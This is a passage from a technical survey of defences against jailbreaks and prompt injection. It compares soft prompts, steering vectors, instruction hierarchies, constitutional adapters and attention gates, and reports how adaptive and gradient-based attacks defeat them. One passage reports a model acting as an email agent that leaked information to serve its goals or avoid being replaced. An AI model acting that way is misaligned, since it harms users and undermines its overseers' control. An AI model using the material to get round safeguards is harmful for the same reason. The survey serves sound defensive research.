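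Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmless answers rose from 71.4% with a written safety prompt to 92.4%. Contrasting the written prompt with no prompt gave 85.4%. Most of the gain came from models with little or no safety training. A version of Llama 2 without such training rose from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Mistral 7B rose from 92.4% to 97.2%.

These were plain requests with no jailbreak attempt. The paper's 2024 preprint adds a small test on Mistral 7B with two static, human-written attacks. The ASR fell from 78% to 23% for a role-play prompt and from 41% to 2% for one that discouraged refusals. There was no test of adaptive attacks. The formula shows one way an adaptive attack could succeed. If the user's text makes the model produce the same scores under both soft prompts, the combined scores are $(1-\gamma)$ times the originals, and the most probable token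 doesn't change.

The effect on ordinary requests was small in two of three models. In the third, Guanaco 7B, the win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%. These tests had only 100 questions each, and none checked whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The adversarial prompt is also a risk, because anyone who copies it from the server can use it to make that model comply with harmful requests.

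### A soft prompt inserted into the answer

When a model processes images as well as text, attackers can also put harmful instructions in a picture or make small changes to an image's pixels to get the model to comply. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2026) noticed in *SafetyReminder* that such models often give the harmful answer and then end it with a warning that the activity is illegal. Such warnings were common at the start and end of answers but rare in the middle.

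They therefore trained a soft prompt of four vectors to go in the middle of an answer. Half of the 512 training examples contain the beginning of a harmful answer, followed by the soft prompt and then a refusal. In the other half, the soft prompt interrupts a harmless answer, and the target is the rest of that answer. During use, the software temporarily inserts the soft prompt after every 16 tokens, and a classifier examines the resulting internal vector. If the classifier detects harmful content, the soft prompt stays in the text. Otherwise, the software removes it and the answer continues.

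The loss combines the probability of the target text with the classifier's error. On four tests with LLaVA 1.5 7B, the average attack success rate was 78.4% without a defence, 74.7% with the classifier loss alone, 19.7% with the text loss alone and 6.2% with both. With the classifier loss alone, the soft prompt learned to produce internal vectors that the classifier recognised as a response to harm, but the model still wrote the harmful answer.

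An earlier version, *The Safety Reminder* (2025), includes a comparison with an ordinary soft prompt, placed at the start of the input and trained on the same data:

| Model and measure | No defence | At the start | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, ASR for harmful requests | 76.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, ASR for altered images | 94.2% | 61.8% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, harmless requests refused | 0.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
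| MiniGPT-v2 7B, ASR for harmful requests | 18.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B, ASR for altered images | 91.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B, harmless requests refused | 11.9% | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, ASR for harmful requests | 19.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, ASR for altered images | 95.4% | 53.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, harmless requests refused | 1.4% | 17.4% | 4.6% |

The two positions worked equally well on harmful requests like those a developer would collect for training. The soft prompt in the answer did better only on altered images, which neither prompt had encountered in training. It can attend to the harmful text the model has just written, which is often clearer evidence than the image. It also sits right before the next token, so little competing context comes after it.

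The two soft prompts differed in more than position. The inserted one came with a classifier and repeated checks, and it stayed out of most harmless answers. This may explain why Qwen2-VL's score on a test of general ability fell from 59.0 to 31.3 with the soft prompt at the start, but only to 55.8 with the inserted one. A fairer test of position would have used the same classifier to switch the soft prompt at the start on and off.

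In the published version, which used different tests, the average attack success rate fell from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.4 and 0.4 points. Tang and colleagues report no attack optimised against the classifier, though an adaptive attacker would obviously target it. The first check comes only after 16 tokens, so a service that displays text as the model generates it would show the user the beginning of a harmful answer.

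### A vector computed from the request

Obidov and colleagues' own defence doesn't wait for the answer. It reads the user's request from inside the model and computes a new vector to suit it:

1. Run harmful and harmless requests through the frozen model and find the layer where their vectors at the last token differ most. In the five models tested, this layer was between 62% and 81% of the way up.
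2. Feed the last token's vector at that layer into a small trained network, which outputs one new vector.
3. Place the new vector after the request at that layer, so that all higher layers can attend to it while the model writes its answer.

Training rewards a refusal after harmful requests and a useful answer after harmless ones. The training set contained 50 attacks of two types. The test set contained 230 new prompts for each of nine attack types and 500 harmless requests chosen because they sound harmful. In one of these, a student who has "bombed" a test wants to apologise to a professor.

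For comparison, Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector at the same layer on the same data:

| Model | ASR: no defence | Fixed vector | Computed vector | Harmless requests answered: no defence | Fixed vector | Computed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 94.5% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 0.7% | 90.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
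| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 93.2% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

The computed vector stopped attacks far better on every model than the fixed one, which made three of the five models easier to attack. Some of this gap comes from the number of trained parameters, which for Llama 3 8B is 4,096 in the fixed vector and about 4.2 million in the network that computes the other vector. The fixed vector also enters so late that the model has few layers left in which to respond to it differently for different requests.

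The comparison therefore doesn't rule out fixed prefixes in general. Every layer processes a soft prompt placed at the input, and each token's query determines how much attention the prompt's vectors get. Results for fixed soft prompts at the input are mixed. The one in Tang and colleagues' comparison worked well on plain harmful requests. Obidov and colleagues re-tested one from earlier work, which lowered the ASR to 1.6% on Llama 3 but only to 62.9% on OpenChat.

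Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but they report no attack optimised against the network itself. The network receives only one vector per request. An attacker with white-box access could search for wording that makes this vector resemble those of harmless requests, and the low attack success rates for existing attacks are weak evidence of how hard that would be.

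### The cost in refusals

General-knowledge tests such as MMLU can't show whether a defence makes a model refuse too much, because their questions rarely sound dangerous. Of the 500 borderline requests, which do test this, Llama 3 answered 94.5% without Mo and colleagues' trained tokens and 75.8% with them, while the tokens lowered its ASR by only about one point. A trained text suffix called Robust Prompt Optimization cut Vicuna's ASR from 35.4% to 3.0%, but the model then answered only 11.8% of the borderline requests.

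Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of each kind of request a service receives. Suppose Vicuna gets 10 jailbreak attempts and 200 harmless requests that sound harmful. At these rates, the suffix would stop about three attacks that would otherwise succeed and make the model refuse about 158 more harmless requests.

A prefix can easily learn to refuse because it can favour the same opening words whatever the input. Training on harmless requests counteracts this tendency. When Tang and colleagues left these requests out of the loss in their earlier version, the ASR on LLaVA fell to between 0% and 1%, but the general-ability score was 28.7, compared with 31.0 for the full method. Mo and colleagues found that giving harmless requests less weight lowered both the ASR and the MMLU score.

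A defence that separates requests better can reduce both kinds of error. The computed vector raised the share of borderline requests that Llama 2 answered from 69.4% with no defence to 93.2%, and it also lowered the ASR. But some requests can't be separated by their text. A teacher who asks the homework tutor for a sample essay and a pupil who pretends to be that teacher may type the same words. To treat them differently, the service would need to check who is asking.

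## Contradictory instructions and long conversations

Role markers in a chat separate the deployer's text from the user's, though they don't show whether a user is a teacher or a pupil. Developers train models to use this separation when the two texts conflict. A learned prefix doesn't fit this scheme well because it contains no written instructions and often sits outside any marked message. It also has to keep working as the conversation grows from one message to hundreds.

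### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a common version that ranks the system prompt first, then the user, the conversation history and tool output. In its example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the model then reads an email. Depending on the context, the email can be just information or an implied request for those details, which the model should decline. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that prompt injections, jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system prompt all violate this ranking when they succeed against a higher-priority instruction.

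*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to prioritize the system prompt over the user prompt. Another model rewrites half of the user prompts so that they conflict with the system prompt. The trained model should reject only the conflicting part of a request and help with the rest. If the system prompt requires French and the user asks for a soup recipe in English, the model should give the recipe in French.

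Training methods like this one take an instruction's priority from the role label on its message, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. They assign no priority to vectors without a label.

A model can also pass tests of the hierarchy without having learned much about roles. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on hierarchy data, gave it system prompts with rules for when to refuse, and then added a sentence that cancelled those rules. The fine-tuned model correctly refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message. But it also refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence was in the system prompt, where it should have carried more weight. Before fine-tuning, the refusal rates were 100% and 74% respectively, so the training had made the model less sensitive to whether the sentence came from the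 user or the system prompt.

### How often the system prompt wins

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, and used a program to check which one the answer followed. The eight models complied at least 94% of the time when given only one instruction, but when given both, they followed the system prompt from 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

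Some of that could come from word order, since the system prompt is always first. To separate the two effects, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the first one won. The table shows how much more often an instruction won in the system prompt than at the start of the user's message:

| Model | Effect of the system role, in points |
|---|---|
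| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| A second Llama model | −26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

Gemma 3's near-zero result is expected, because the model has no system role and its chat format joins the system text to the user's message. The negative results on three models are more surprising, since they mean that a deployer's instruction had less effect in the system prompt than it would have had in the user's message.

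Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were also among the four models on which Chen and colleagues compared DefensiveTokens with written defences. Written system prompts may have performed poorly there partly because system prompts have little influence on the models, though the competing instructions in that experiment came from data, not from the user.

Wording also affected the results. When the user's message imitated a jailbreak, both Llama models followed the system prompt 2% of the time or less, while the three models with a clear positive effect showed no comparable drop. Stressing the system prompt's authority added 27 points for gpt-oss-20b and almost nothing for Llama 3.1 8B. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) describes a related pattern in which models often ignore the rule that system prompts come first but defer strongly to social cues such as claims of expertise or consensus.

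These tests covered format and style in single exchanges, and the models were fairly small. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect of the system role grew with model size, so the leading commercial models may do much better. It is also unclear whether a model that follows a conflicting instruction about bullet points would follow one about something dangerous.

Llama 3.1 8B still represented the conflict internally. A simple classifier reading the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on which instructions and wordings were used. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then built a steering vector from similar classifiers and added it at layer 12 as the model generated its answer. On four of the 41 conflicts, this raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt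 from 13.2% to 53.0%. Another vector, taken from the classifier that best separated the outcomes, raised it only to 15.6%, so a direction that predicts behaviour well may be a poor one for changing it.

A system prompt can also conflict with the model's own habits. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in one field only, and it refused just 17.9% of ordinary off-topic questions and 1.4% of disguised ones. Their remedy runs the model twice for each token, once with the deployer's system prompt and once with a default prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

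$$z = z_{\text{sys}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}})$$

As before, $z$ is a token's score and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 1$, the refusal rates rose to 60.6% and 15.4%. Acceptance of on-topic questions fell in all five models, from 98.9% to 72.5% in this one, although the paper describes it as stable. A developer could amplify a learned prefix in the same way, since the two opposed soft prompts in the previous chapter already work by contrasting scores.

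### Prefixes without a role marker

A learned prefix might gain some authority simply by coming first, if a model's treatment of text depends partly on position. Wang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to treat system text as instructions and user text as data, and the model apparently learned to give special weight to whatever came first. It made this distinction reliably when the system prompt began with the main instruction, but its success rate in one test fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came first. Blank tokens also weakened the main instruction, as did renumbering the positions so that it appeared to be further from the start.

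A prefix placed first could benefit from this habit, but it would also push the written system prompt further back, which might weaken that prompt. Both effects are inferences, because the experiment used only text. A developer who combines a soft prompt with a written system prompt should test whether the model still follows the written one.

A learned prefix may steer a model without being treated as an authoritative instruction. A model has to recognise a written instruction as one before it can follow it, whereas training adjusts a prefix in whatever way produces the desired output. But training prepares the prefix only for inputs like those in its examples, which may not include users who argue.

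Laguna and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they placed a written instruction after a Cartridge, telling the model to use the document only when it was relevant. In some settings the instruction reduced the number of answers that wrongly cited the document, but it never restored the model's normal behaviour. Training the Cartridge for longer didn't help either.

So a prefix with no role marker can keep steering the model despite an explicit written instruction against it. This is only mildly encouraging for a deployer who wants a prefix to resist hostile users, because the Cartridge's persistence was a defect of its training and nobody was trying to find wording that would defeat it.

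Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, studied a case close to the one that matters here. They trained one vector to replace a whole system prompt of up to 3,000 tokens, using two losses. The first trains the vector so that the frozen model can reconstruct the prompt's text from it, with the help of a second trained vector that means roughly "repeat the above". The second is the KL loss described earlier.

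On role-play and school mathematics, the vector kept 98.9% of the full prompt's performance on average. In role-play with Llama 3.1 8B, answers won 69.3% of comparisons when the model was given the full prompt, 66.2% when it was given the single vector, and 46.7% when it was given an ordinary one-vector soft prompt. The role-play prompts also included an instruction never to reveal that it was an AI, which the model followed in a published sample.

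But the role-play questions averaged about 26 tokens, and the benchmarks scored style and correct answers, not whether the model stayed in role when a user insisted that it stop. A suitable test would send the same contradictory user messages to the model under the full system prompt and under its one-vector replacement. No such comparison appears to have been published, so it is still unknown whether a learned prefix that reproduces a system prompt's behaviour also takes the same priority over user messages.

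### Drift over a conversation

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. In each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt.

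In 200 conversations, the chatbots gradually stopped following their own system prompts and began following the other chatbot's, without being asked to. The other chatbot's replies filled more and more of the context and served as examples, as with the pirate who slips into plain English.

Li and colleagues also measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, after the other speaker's message. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own tokens stay within a narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while the other speaker's tokens can fall outside it. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which the wording of competing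 text can matter more than its length.

The measurements don't prove that falling attention causes the drift. Li and colleagues plotted a single head and say that they show only that the two occur together. As a partial test, they raised the attention on the system prompt directly. If a head gives the prompt a share $\pi$, their method replaces it with

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 < k < 1$$

and scales down the rest so that the weights still sum to 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Chatbots then followed their prompts for longer, at some cost in general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before user messages also helped, and in the later rounds it worked better, although the copies used up a good part of the context.

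LLaMA2 is an old model with a context window of only 4,096 tokens, but the problem persists. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which models follow instructions less well as the context gets longer. But the decline may level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes drift as a random process that stays within bounds rather than a steady decline.

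### Constitutional Adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compared written system prompts with changes that act at every token position and so don't depend on attention to the start of the text. They began with Anthropic's constitution, a public document about the values and priorities the company wants its Claude models to have. They used Claude Opus 5 to turn it into about 18,000 training documents, most of which were stories about an AI that behaves well and some of which were conversations about difficult dilemmas. None contained a jailbreak or a harmful request.

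The researchers trained two kinds of small addition on these documents while keeping the model's weights frozen. One was a LoRA on the attention output matrices. The other was a set of steering vectors, one per layer, whose strength varies with the text:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \gamma\,\text{ReLU}\left(w^\top h_t + b\right) v$$

Here $h_t$ is the internal vector at position $t$, and $v$ is the trained direction. The trained values $w$ and $b$ determine how much of $v$ to add, ReLU sets negative amounts to zero, and $\gamma$ scales the result.

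The formula has no softmax, so more text elsewhere in the context doesn't dilute the addition at position $t$. A LoRA has the same advantage, because every token passes through the changed matrix. An attacker's words can still affect $h_t$ and so change how much the model adds.

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents can weaken a model's safety training even when the documents are harmless. Lowet and Kurzeja therefore trained a second set of adapters as a control, using similar documents based on a handbook about careful work, which gave advice on topics such as cooking and gardening and didn't mention ethics. Used alone, the control adapters made most jailbreaks more successful. Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted them from the constitution-trained adapters, which removed much of what the two sets had in common, such as writing style. The resulting adapters are the constitutional adapters.

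The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B. For comparison, the researchers tried a short written instruction to refuse harmful requests, a roughly 7,700-token summary of the constitution, and an ordinary steering vector computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the ASR without a defence, then how many points each defence lowered it by. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs.

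| Attack | No defence | Short instruction | Constitution summary | Refusal vector | Adapter: steering | Adapter: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four static attacks, average | 34.9% | 21.9 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
| 75 random variations of a request | 76.1% | 60.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 47.4 | 63.1 |
| Single requests refined by another model | 44.3% | 18.1 | 25.4 | 40.6 | 30.5 | 41.2 |
| Conversation that escalates gradually | 99.2% | 3.2 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 15.3 | 23.9 |
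| Conversation built around related topics | 95.0% | 4.9 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 44.0 | 36.2 |

The written instructions did about as well as most of the alternatives against single messages, but almost nothing against the two kinds of conversation. In those conversations, constitution-trained additions lowered the ASR by about 15 points on average, and the adapters lowered it by about 30 points more than their control versions did.

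Even so, these conversations succeeded about two-thirds of the time against the adapters. Results also varied a lot between training runs. On the gradually escalating conversation, the three sets of steering vectors gained 3.5, 14.3 and 28.2 points.

Conversations are longer than single messages, and they also let the attacker adapt to each reply. To test the effect of length alone, Lowet and Kurzeja placed up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the written instructions and the attack. As the filler grew, the instructions protected the model less, and eventually the model did worse with them than without them. The refusal vector and the adapters kept working at every length.

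Dilution explains only part of this, because if attention to an instruction fades, the model should behave as if it had no instruction, not worse. The test also used only one type of attack, because filler changed the results of the other attacks too much, even on the undefended model. The test is good evidence that a written instruction at the start of a long input can fail, but weaker evidence about why it fails.

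The refusal vector also acts at every position, and its effect survived the filler, but it gained only about 8 points against the two kinds of conversation. Acting at every position is therefore not enough by itself, and what the additions learned from their training documents must also have mattered.

The adapters also helped in a test with no attacker. In 39.3% of runs, the undefended model, acting as an email agent, leaked embarrassing information to serve its goals or avoid being replaced. With the adapters, it did so in about 3%. The constitution summary roughly halved the undefended model's rate, while the short instruction made no clear difference.

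This protection made the model less useful. On two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, the adapters and the refusal vector raised refusals by 10 to 18 points. On the easier set, the undefended model refused 5% of requests, while the model with adapters refused about 25%, counting partial refusals as half. The share of programming tasks solved fell from 45.8% to about 25% with the LoRA adapters and to about 38% with the steering adapters. Both lowered accuracy at calling software tools by 13 to 14 points. The short written instruction lowered scores by 1.4 points on each of those tests.

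A deployer can reduce these drawbacks by lowering $\gamma$, or by raising it only for users who seem to be attempting a jailbreak. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attacks that use gradients to defeat the adapter itself.

### Learned prefixes on long input

The comparison in *Constitutional Adapters* covers written prompts, not learned prefixes. Its main model is also unusual because only one layer in four uses full attention. The other layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, so they have no list of keys and values for a prefix to join, and the formula for the prefix share doesn't apply to them. The paper also tests three other model families, including Llama 3.1 8B, which uses full attention throughout. In all three, the adapters' effects were in the same direction but somewhat smaller and less consistent.

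No published test seems to put filler between a learned prefix and an attack. An older experiment on long documents looks relevant but is inconclusive. Li, Aitken and colleagues (2023), in *Prefix-Propagation*, trained prefixes for Longformer, a model designed for long text. Prefix-tuning scored 75.3 at recognising extremist news articles, compared with 81.5 for full fine-tuning. On questions that required combining several documents, prefix-tuning answered only 38.9% correctly, compared with 74.0% for full fine-tuning.

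Dilution probably did not cause those gaps. In Longformer, most tokens attend only to their neighbours and a few special positions, but every token can attend to the prefix. The amount of text that shares a token's attention with the prefix therefore stays about the same however long the document is. A modified prefix, whose vectors could attend to the text and change from layer to layer, scored 81.8 on the news articles, so the gaps may have come from using fixed vectors.

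The claim that a learned prefix fades like a system prompt is therefore an inference. It rests mainly on both competing for attention in the same softmax from the same position. A prefix trained on long stretches of competing text might develop higher key scores and keep its influence longer, but DefensiveTokens and most of the other prefixes in the preceding chapters were trained mainly on short inputs.

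Refreshing a learned prefix is also harder than repeating a sentence. Hardalov and colleagues point out that inserting a Cartridge at the start of a conversation already in progress invalidates the keys and values stored for that conversation, so the model has to process it all again. Placing a second copy near the end would avoid this, but the vectors were trained for the first positions. A developer who expects long conversations could instead train the vectors for a later position, as Tang and colleagues did with the soft prompt they placed inside the answer.

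## Adaptive attackers, and defences that change attention directly

A learned prefix stays the same after training, whatever text follows it. An attacker who writes part of that text can try one wording, see what the model does and try another. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

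The training data adds to the problem. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training examples, so the defence can learn to rely on any cue that separates the attacks in those examples from ordinary text. An adaptive attacker looks for text without that cue. For example, when Chen and colleagues tested DefensiveTokens, fixed attacks almost never succeeded, but a gradient-based attack still succeeded 48.8% of the time.

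Published defences have repeatedly failed under adaptive testing. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of them and reached success rates above 90% on most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One of the 12 was Robust Prompt Optimization, the trained text described in an earlier chapter, which cut Vicuna's ASR to 3.0%. Against adaptive attacks, its ASR was 96% to 98%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. Failing to break a defence is little evidence of robustness unless the testers tried hard. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that didn't leak, in 15,000 attacks, used a filter written in ordinary code to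 check each answer before the user saw it. A filter suits this task because the deployer knows exactly what must not appear. It would be much harder to write one that detects whether a hidden line has swayed a summary of a CV.

### Defences that train the weights

Training the weights doesn't remove the gap between static and adaptive attacks. The 70-billion-parameter version of *Meta-SecAlign*, an improved form of SecAlign, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% on AlpacaFarm's fixed injections and 47.1% under a gradient-based attack. The undefended model's adaptive ASR was 98.1%, so the training helped. In another benchmark, AgentDojo, an agent uses tools such as email and banking software, and injections appear in the tools' output. Nasr and colleagues used a different attack there and raised the defended model's ASR from the reported 2% to 96%. Meta-SecAlign's developers acknowledge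 that it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tried to build the difference between instructions and data into the model's input. The deployer's software labels each token as one or the other, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$$

ASIDE rotates the embedding of every word in a document, so the same word has a different embedding there than in an instruction, and nothing an attacker writes in the document can prevent the rotation. Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions that included no attacks. Compared with models that had only markers and a written explanation, ASIDE lowered the attack success rate, averaged over six models, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one collection of injections and from 45.6%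 to 28.1% on another.

The rotation itself seems to matter. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words their unrotated embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often. But all the attacks came from existing collections, so these results don't show how ASIDE would fare against an attacker who knew about the rotation.

### A gate for each attention head

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the model's weights frozen and trained a small adjustment to attention. Their software labels each token as trusted (the system prompt, the user's message and the model's own output), untrusted (tool output) or template (role markers). Each attention head has nine trained numbers, one for every combination of the attending token's label and the attended token's label.

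If $c_i$ is the label of token $i$ and $g$ is the head's table of trained numbers, the score before the softmax becomes

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \log \sigma\left(g_{c_i, c_j}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, called a gate. Because the softmax takes the exponential of the score, adding $\log \sigma(g)$ multiplies the token's raw weight by $\sigma(g)$. For an untrusted token $u$ and a trusted token $t$, the new attention weights $\tilde a$ satisfy

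$$\frac{\tilde a_{iu}}{\tilde a_{it}} = \frac{\sigma\left(g_{c_i,\,\text{untrusted}}\right)}{\sigma\left(g_{c_i,\,\text{trusted}}\right)} \cdot \frac{a_{iu}}{a_{it}}$$

A prefix can't change this ratio for fixed inputs to a layer, because it scales down the attention on all content equally.

Suppose that one head in the recruiter's model puts 40% of its attention on the recruiter's instruction, 50% on the hidden line in the CV and 10% on the candidate's work history. A prefix might take 40% of the head's attention. Alternatively, the head might have a gate of 0.9 for trusted tokens and 0.1 for untrusted ones:

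| Text | Neither | With the prefix | With the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's instruction | 40% | 24% | 86% |
| Hidden line | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Work history | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Prefix | – | 40% | – |

The hidden line still gets more attention than the instruction with the prefix, but only about a seventh as much as the instruction with the gates. It gets five times as much attention as the work history in every column, and this ratio doesn't change because both are in the untrusted CV. The gates in a single head can't separate an injected sentence from the document around it.

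The model can still read the CV because the gates differ between heads. Most of the trained heads shifted attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted it towards that text. To check that these differences matter, Shilov and colleagues also tried an untrained gate that was the same in every head of GPT-OSS-20B. When it cut the raw weight of untrusted tokens to about a quarter, the agent completed 60.8% of its AgentDojo tasks under attack, but fixed attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time. Cutting the weight to about a tenth lowered the attack success rate to 1.5%, but also lowered task completion to 50.8%. With trained gates, the agent completed 59.6% of tasks and the attack success rate was 1.1%.

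Like a prefix, the gates are fixed after training, so an attacker can adapt to them. In the example, the gates divide the hidden line's weight relative to the instruction by nine. Wording that raises the hidden line's score by 2.2 points restores the original ratio, since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9. The gates therefore make an attack harder in each head but don't rule it out.

### Heads of Security under adaptive attack

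Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, and the method trains 9 numbers per head, for a total of $80 \times 64 \times 9 = 46{,}080$. Meta-SecAlign trains 349 million on the same model, using the same kind of preference data.

For an attack with black-box access, Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model against each version of the target. They then tried every trained attacker on every version, using 100 goals from InjecAgent that were not in the training data. The adaptive rows give the highest ASR that any attacker reached:

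| Model and attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, adaptive | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adaptive | 97% | 85% | 10% |

The fixed attacks would have been useless for choosing a defence for GPT-OSS-20B, because they never succeeded even on the undefended model. Their results can also mislead. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% on InjecAgent. When Shilov and colleagues reproduced that test on their 100 goals, at least 90% of the model's outputs were not valid actions, and each of those counted as a failed attack.

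The 1% and 10% ASRs are low partly because the attackers had trouble learning. The one trained against Heads of Security on Llama never succeeded during training, so it had no successes to learn from. The highest ASRs against Heads of Security in the table came from attackers trained against Meta-SecAlign. When GPT-OSS-20B used less reasoning before it answered, the attacker trained against Heads of Security succeeded 40% of the time in training and 36% on the test goals. Heads of Security still did much better than Meta-SecAlign, whose highest ASR in that setting was 82%, but 36% is a better guide than 10% to what a more capable attacker might achieve.

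White-box attacks worked much more often. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to adapt an existing gradient-based attack to Heads of Security on GPT-OSS-20B over 50 rounds. On AgentDojo, the adapted attack needed 2.6 to 2.7 times as much computation to succeed on half of the test cases against Heads of Security as against the other two versions. On InjecAgent, it needed 3.2 to 3.6 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Heads of Security, since nobody adapted the attack to Meta-SecAlign in the same way.

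With the full budget on InjecAgent, however, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases against Heads of Security, 95% against the undefended model and 100% against Meta-SecAlign. The budget was $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per case, which one H100 processor could in principle perform in about two minutes. Security researchers usually expect a defence to withstand a few days of computation, so a threefold increase in the computation required is small.

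The original attack succeeded against Heads of Security on 48% of the AgentDojo cases but only 2% of the InjecAgent cases with the same budget. The adapted attack reached 90% on InjecAgent, partly because it was stronger in general; it also raised the rate on the undefended model from 31% to 95%. But a developer who had run only the original attack, and only on InjecAgent, would have thought the defence nearly unbreakable.

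White-box attacks on Llama-3.3-70B took so much more compute that Shilov and colleagues tested only 20 cases. The attack succeeded on 12 without a defence, 6 with Meta-SecAlign and 7 with Heads of Security, but 20 cases are too few to rank the two defences.

### Effects on ordinary work

When people put solved examples before a question to show the model what they want, as they often do, Meta-SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Its developers' tests didn't reveal this weakness. With one example, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered 93.7% of a set of school mathematics problems without either defence, 93.2% with Heads of Security and 2.0% with Meta-SecAlign. With five examples on MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge test, the scores were 56.3%, 54.8% and 16.1%. Meta-SecAlign's MMLU-Pro score recovered to 54.0% when each example was in a separate turn of the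 conversation, the format its developers had used.

The design of Heads of Security gives it an advantage in these tests, because all the text in them is trusted and the gates can shift attention only between that text and the role markers. If every token had the same label, the gates in Llama would cancel out in the softmax and the model would behave exactly as it does without them.

Tasks with untrusted text are a better test of how much the gates hurt performance, and the results are mixed. On AgentDojo without attacks, Heads of Security raised Llama's completion rate from 53.7% to 58.5%. On AgentDyn, a similar test with shopping, programming and everyday tasks, it lowered the rate from 33.7% to 18.3%, while Meta-SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the version used for the paper's main results lowered the AgentDyn rate from 58.3% to 41.7%. A milder version lowered it only to 55.0%,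 but fixed attacks then succeeded 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the main version.

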